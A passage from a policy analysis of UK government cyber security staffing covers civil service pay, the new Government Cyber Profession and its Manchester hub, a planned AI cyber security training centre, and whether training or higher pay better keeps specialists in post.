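Departments told the National Audit Office that pay and the civil service's recruitment process were among the main obstacles. In May 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee agreed that the government had long been unwilling to pay enough for experienced staff, though it noted some recent improvement. A single average for "cyber" jobs would hide large differences in the pay gap, since the field includes both people who write policies and people who can take malware apart.

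The NCSC has advertised for an AI security architect at £55,758 a year. That is well above the average British salary, but the job combines two of the scarcest skills in technology. An NCSC architect could get a large pay rise by moving to another public body. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. In 2025 the armed forces opened a fast route into military cyber jobs, with a starting salary of over £40,000 and up to £25,000 more for specialist skills.

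With the employer's pension and national insurance contributions, a £55,758 post costs the government about £80,000 a year. If the NERV Centre spent its whole £70 million on such posts, it could fund 175 of them for five years. It will also need to buy computing and software, so it will employ fewer people than that, but the budget can still pay for a substantial team. Recruiting 100 AI security architects at that salary could be harder than funding their posts.

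### The Government Cyber Profession

In the January action plan, DSIT named "a digital skills shortfall" among the main causes of the government's weak security. It also admitted that public bodies would miss a target, set in 2022, for all of them to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. The first year of independent checks had found widespread weaknesses in keeping a list of the systems an organisation owns, watching them for intruders, and planning what to do after an attack. These basic tasks need staff who know the organisation well, so a department that relies on short contracts will struggle with them.

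DSIT's response to the skills shortage was a Government Cyber Profession, a civil service career group that crosses departments, like those for economists and lawyers. The NCSC and DSIT launched it in March and were to run it together (Trendall, 2026, *Cyber profession plans unveiled*). Ministers have since reorganised the departments, and it is unclear which one has taken over DSIT's part.

The profession will have a central recruitment hub. The government promised only to "streamline" hiring, but an obvious way to do that would be to let candidates apply once and be considered by several departments. The profession will also have a career framework based on the standards of the UK Cyber Security Council, the professional body for the field. Common standards would help a specialist who moves from the tax authority to a health agency, because the new employer would know what the old job title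 meant.

The government promised a "competitive total employee offer". The word "total" probably matters, because the civil service pays about 29% of salary into an employee's pension, far more than most private companies do, so the whole package compares better with industry than the salary alone. This may persuade a 45-year-old with a family, but a pension doesn't help a 25-year-old pay rent in central Manchester.

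Global Government Forum's *UK government launches cyber profession to bolster public sector IT resilience* (2026) adds that the profession will have a cyber academy and an apprenticeship scheme. The government chose the North West of England as the profession's main hub. The profession is based around Manchester and the NCSC helps to run it, so the centre announced in October sounds very similar to the academy that the government had already promised its cyber specialists in March.

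| Body | Who is behind it | Purpose | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Cyber Profession, with its academy | NCSC and DSIT | Recruiting and training government cyber staff | Launched in March 2026 |
| AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence | NCSC | Training government cyber and AI specialists | Announced in October 2026 |
| CHART | GCHQ and three universities | Research on how people and AI work together | Launched in November 2026 |
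| Manchester Digital Campus | Civil service | Offices for digital and AI staff | Planned |

The October centre may be the academy's AI branch, or even the academy under a new name. This is an inference from the descriptions, but it would help explain why the Treasury gave no sum for the centre. If the two are separate, civil servants who want to learn to check an AI tool's findings will have two places to apply, and the NCSC will have to find teachers for both from the same small group of experts.

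### Is training the right answer?

The government's own trials provide a good argument for training. If GC3 was right that how teams used an AI model mattered more than which one they chose, teaching people to use the tools well could improve results more than paying for a better tool. But that conclusion came from one month's work, and newer models may take less skill to use.

Checking the tools' alerts could also require many staff. In the earlier scanning example, the alerts for a single flaw would keep a specialist busy for most of a working year. If the NERV Centre ran 50 such searches a year, it would need about 45 full-time staff for this work alone. AI could do some of it, but people would still have to decide which hospital to phone first and what to tell it.

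The usual objection is that trained staff leave. Suppose the centre trains 100 people a year. If they stay in government for two years on average, about 200 will eventually be in post at any time, or about 400 if they stay for four. Doubling the time people stay therefore adds as many staff as doubling the number trained, and those staff have more experience.

Higher pay can therefore cost less than it seems to. In an invented example, if training someone costs £20,000 and they leave after two years, the government has paid £10,000 per year of work on top of their salary. If an extra £5,000 a year persuades them to stay for four years, the training and the pay rise each cost £5,000 per year of work, so the total is the same. The real case is less favourable because the government would also have to give the rise to colleagues who would have stayed anyway. But without better pay, the government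 could easily end up paying to train people who then leave for the private sector.

That would not be a total loss to the country. A specialist who leaves the NCSC for a water company will know what to do when a warning arrives from the NERV Centre. Private infrastructure companies will have to do many of the repairs, so ministers might even want some trainees to join them. Ministers would have less reason to be pleased if most trainees went to banks or to AI companies in California. The government could make people repay part of the cost of their training if they leave within a couple of years, though this might put off the applicants with the most job options.

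A harder problem is that nobody knows which skills will be scarce when the trainees finish. If the centre takes a year to open and its course lasts another, the first group will finish in late 2028. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would double about five times in those two years. A course on prompting the models of 2026 would be useless by then, and a course on finding common flaws by hand might be too.

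Some skills should last longer, such as knowing how a hospital's systems depend on one another and which of them can go offline during the working day. Staff also have to persuade the hospital's managers to act, which is the political side of defence that Chismon described. AI models will probably get better at the technical part of this work, but a manager who has to cancel operations will want an explanation from a person who is accountable for the advice. Short courses that staff repeat every year would work better than one long course at the start of a career, because the centre could replace the technical material as the tools change.

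AI could also take away the work that beginners learn from. A junior analyst traditionally spends a year or two reading alerts, most of them false, and learns to recognise the real ones. If agents read the alerts instead, departments will have less reason to hire juniors. This will affect apprentices in the new profession first, and in ten years there may be few experienced people left to check the agents.

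The Manchester centre could give them the practice they lack. Trainees could defend one of AISI's simulated company networks against an AI attacker, and would face more attacks in a month than most council IT teams see in years. Their mistakes would hurt nobody, and they could try again the next day.
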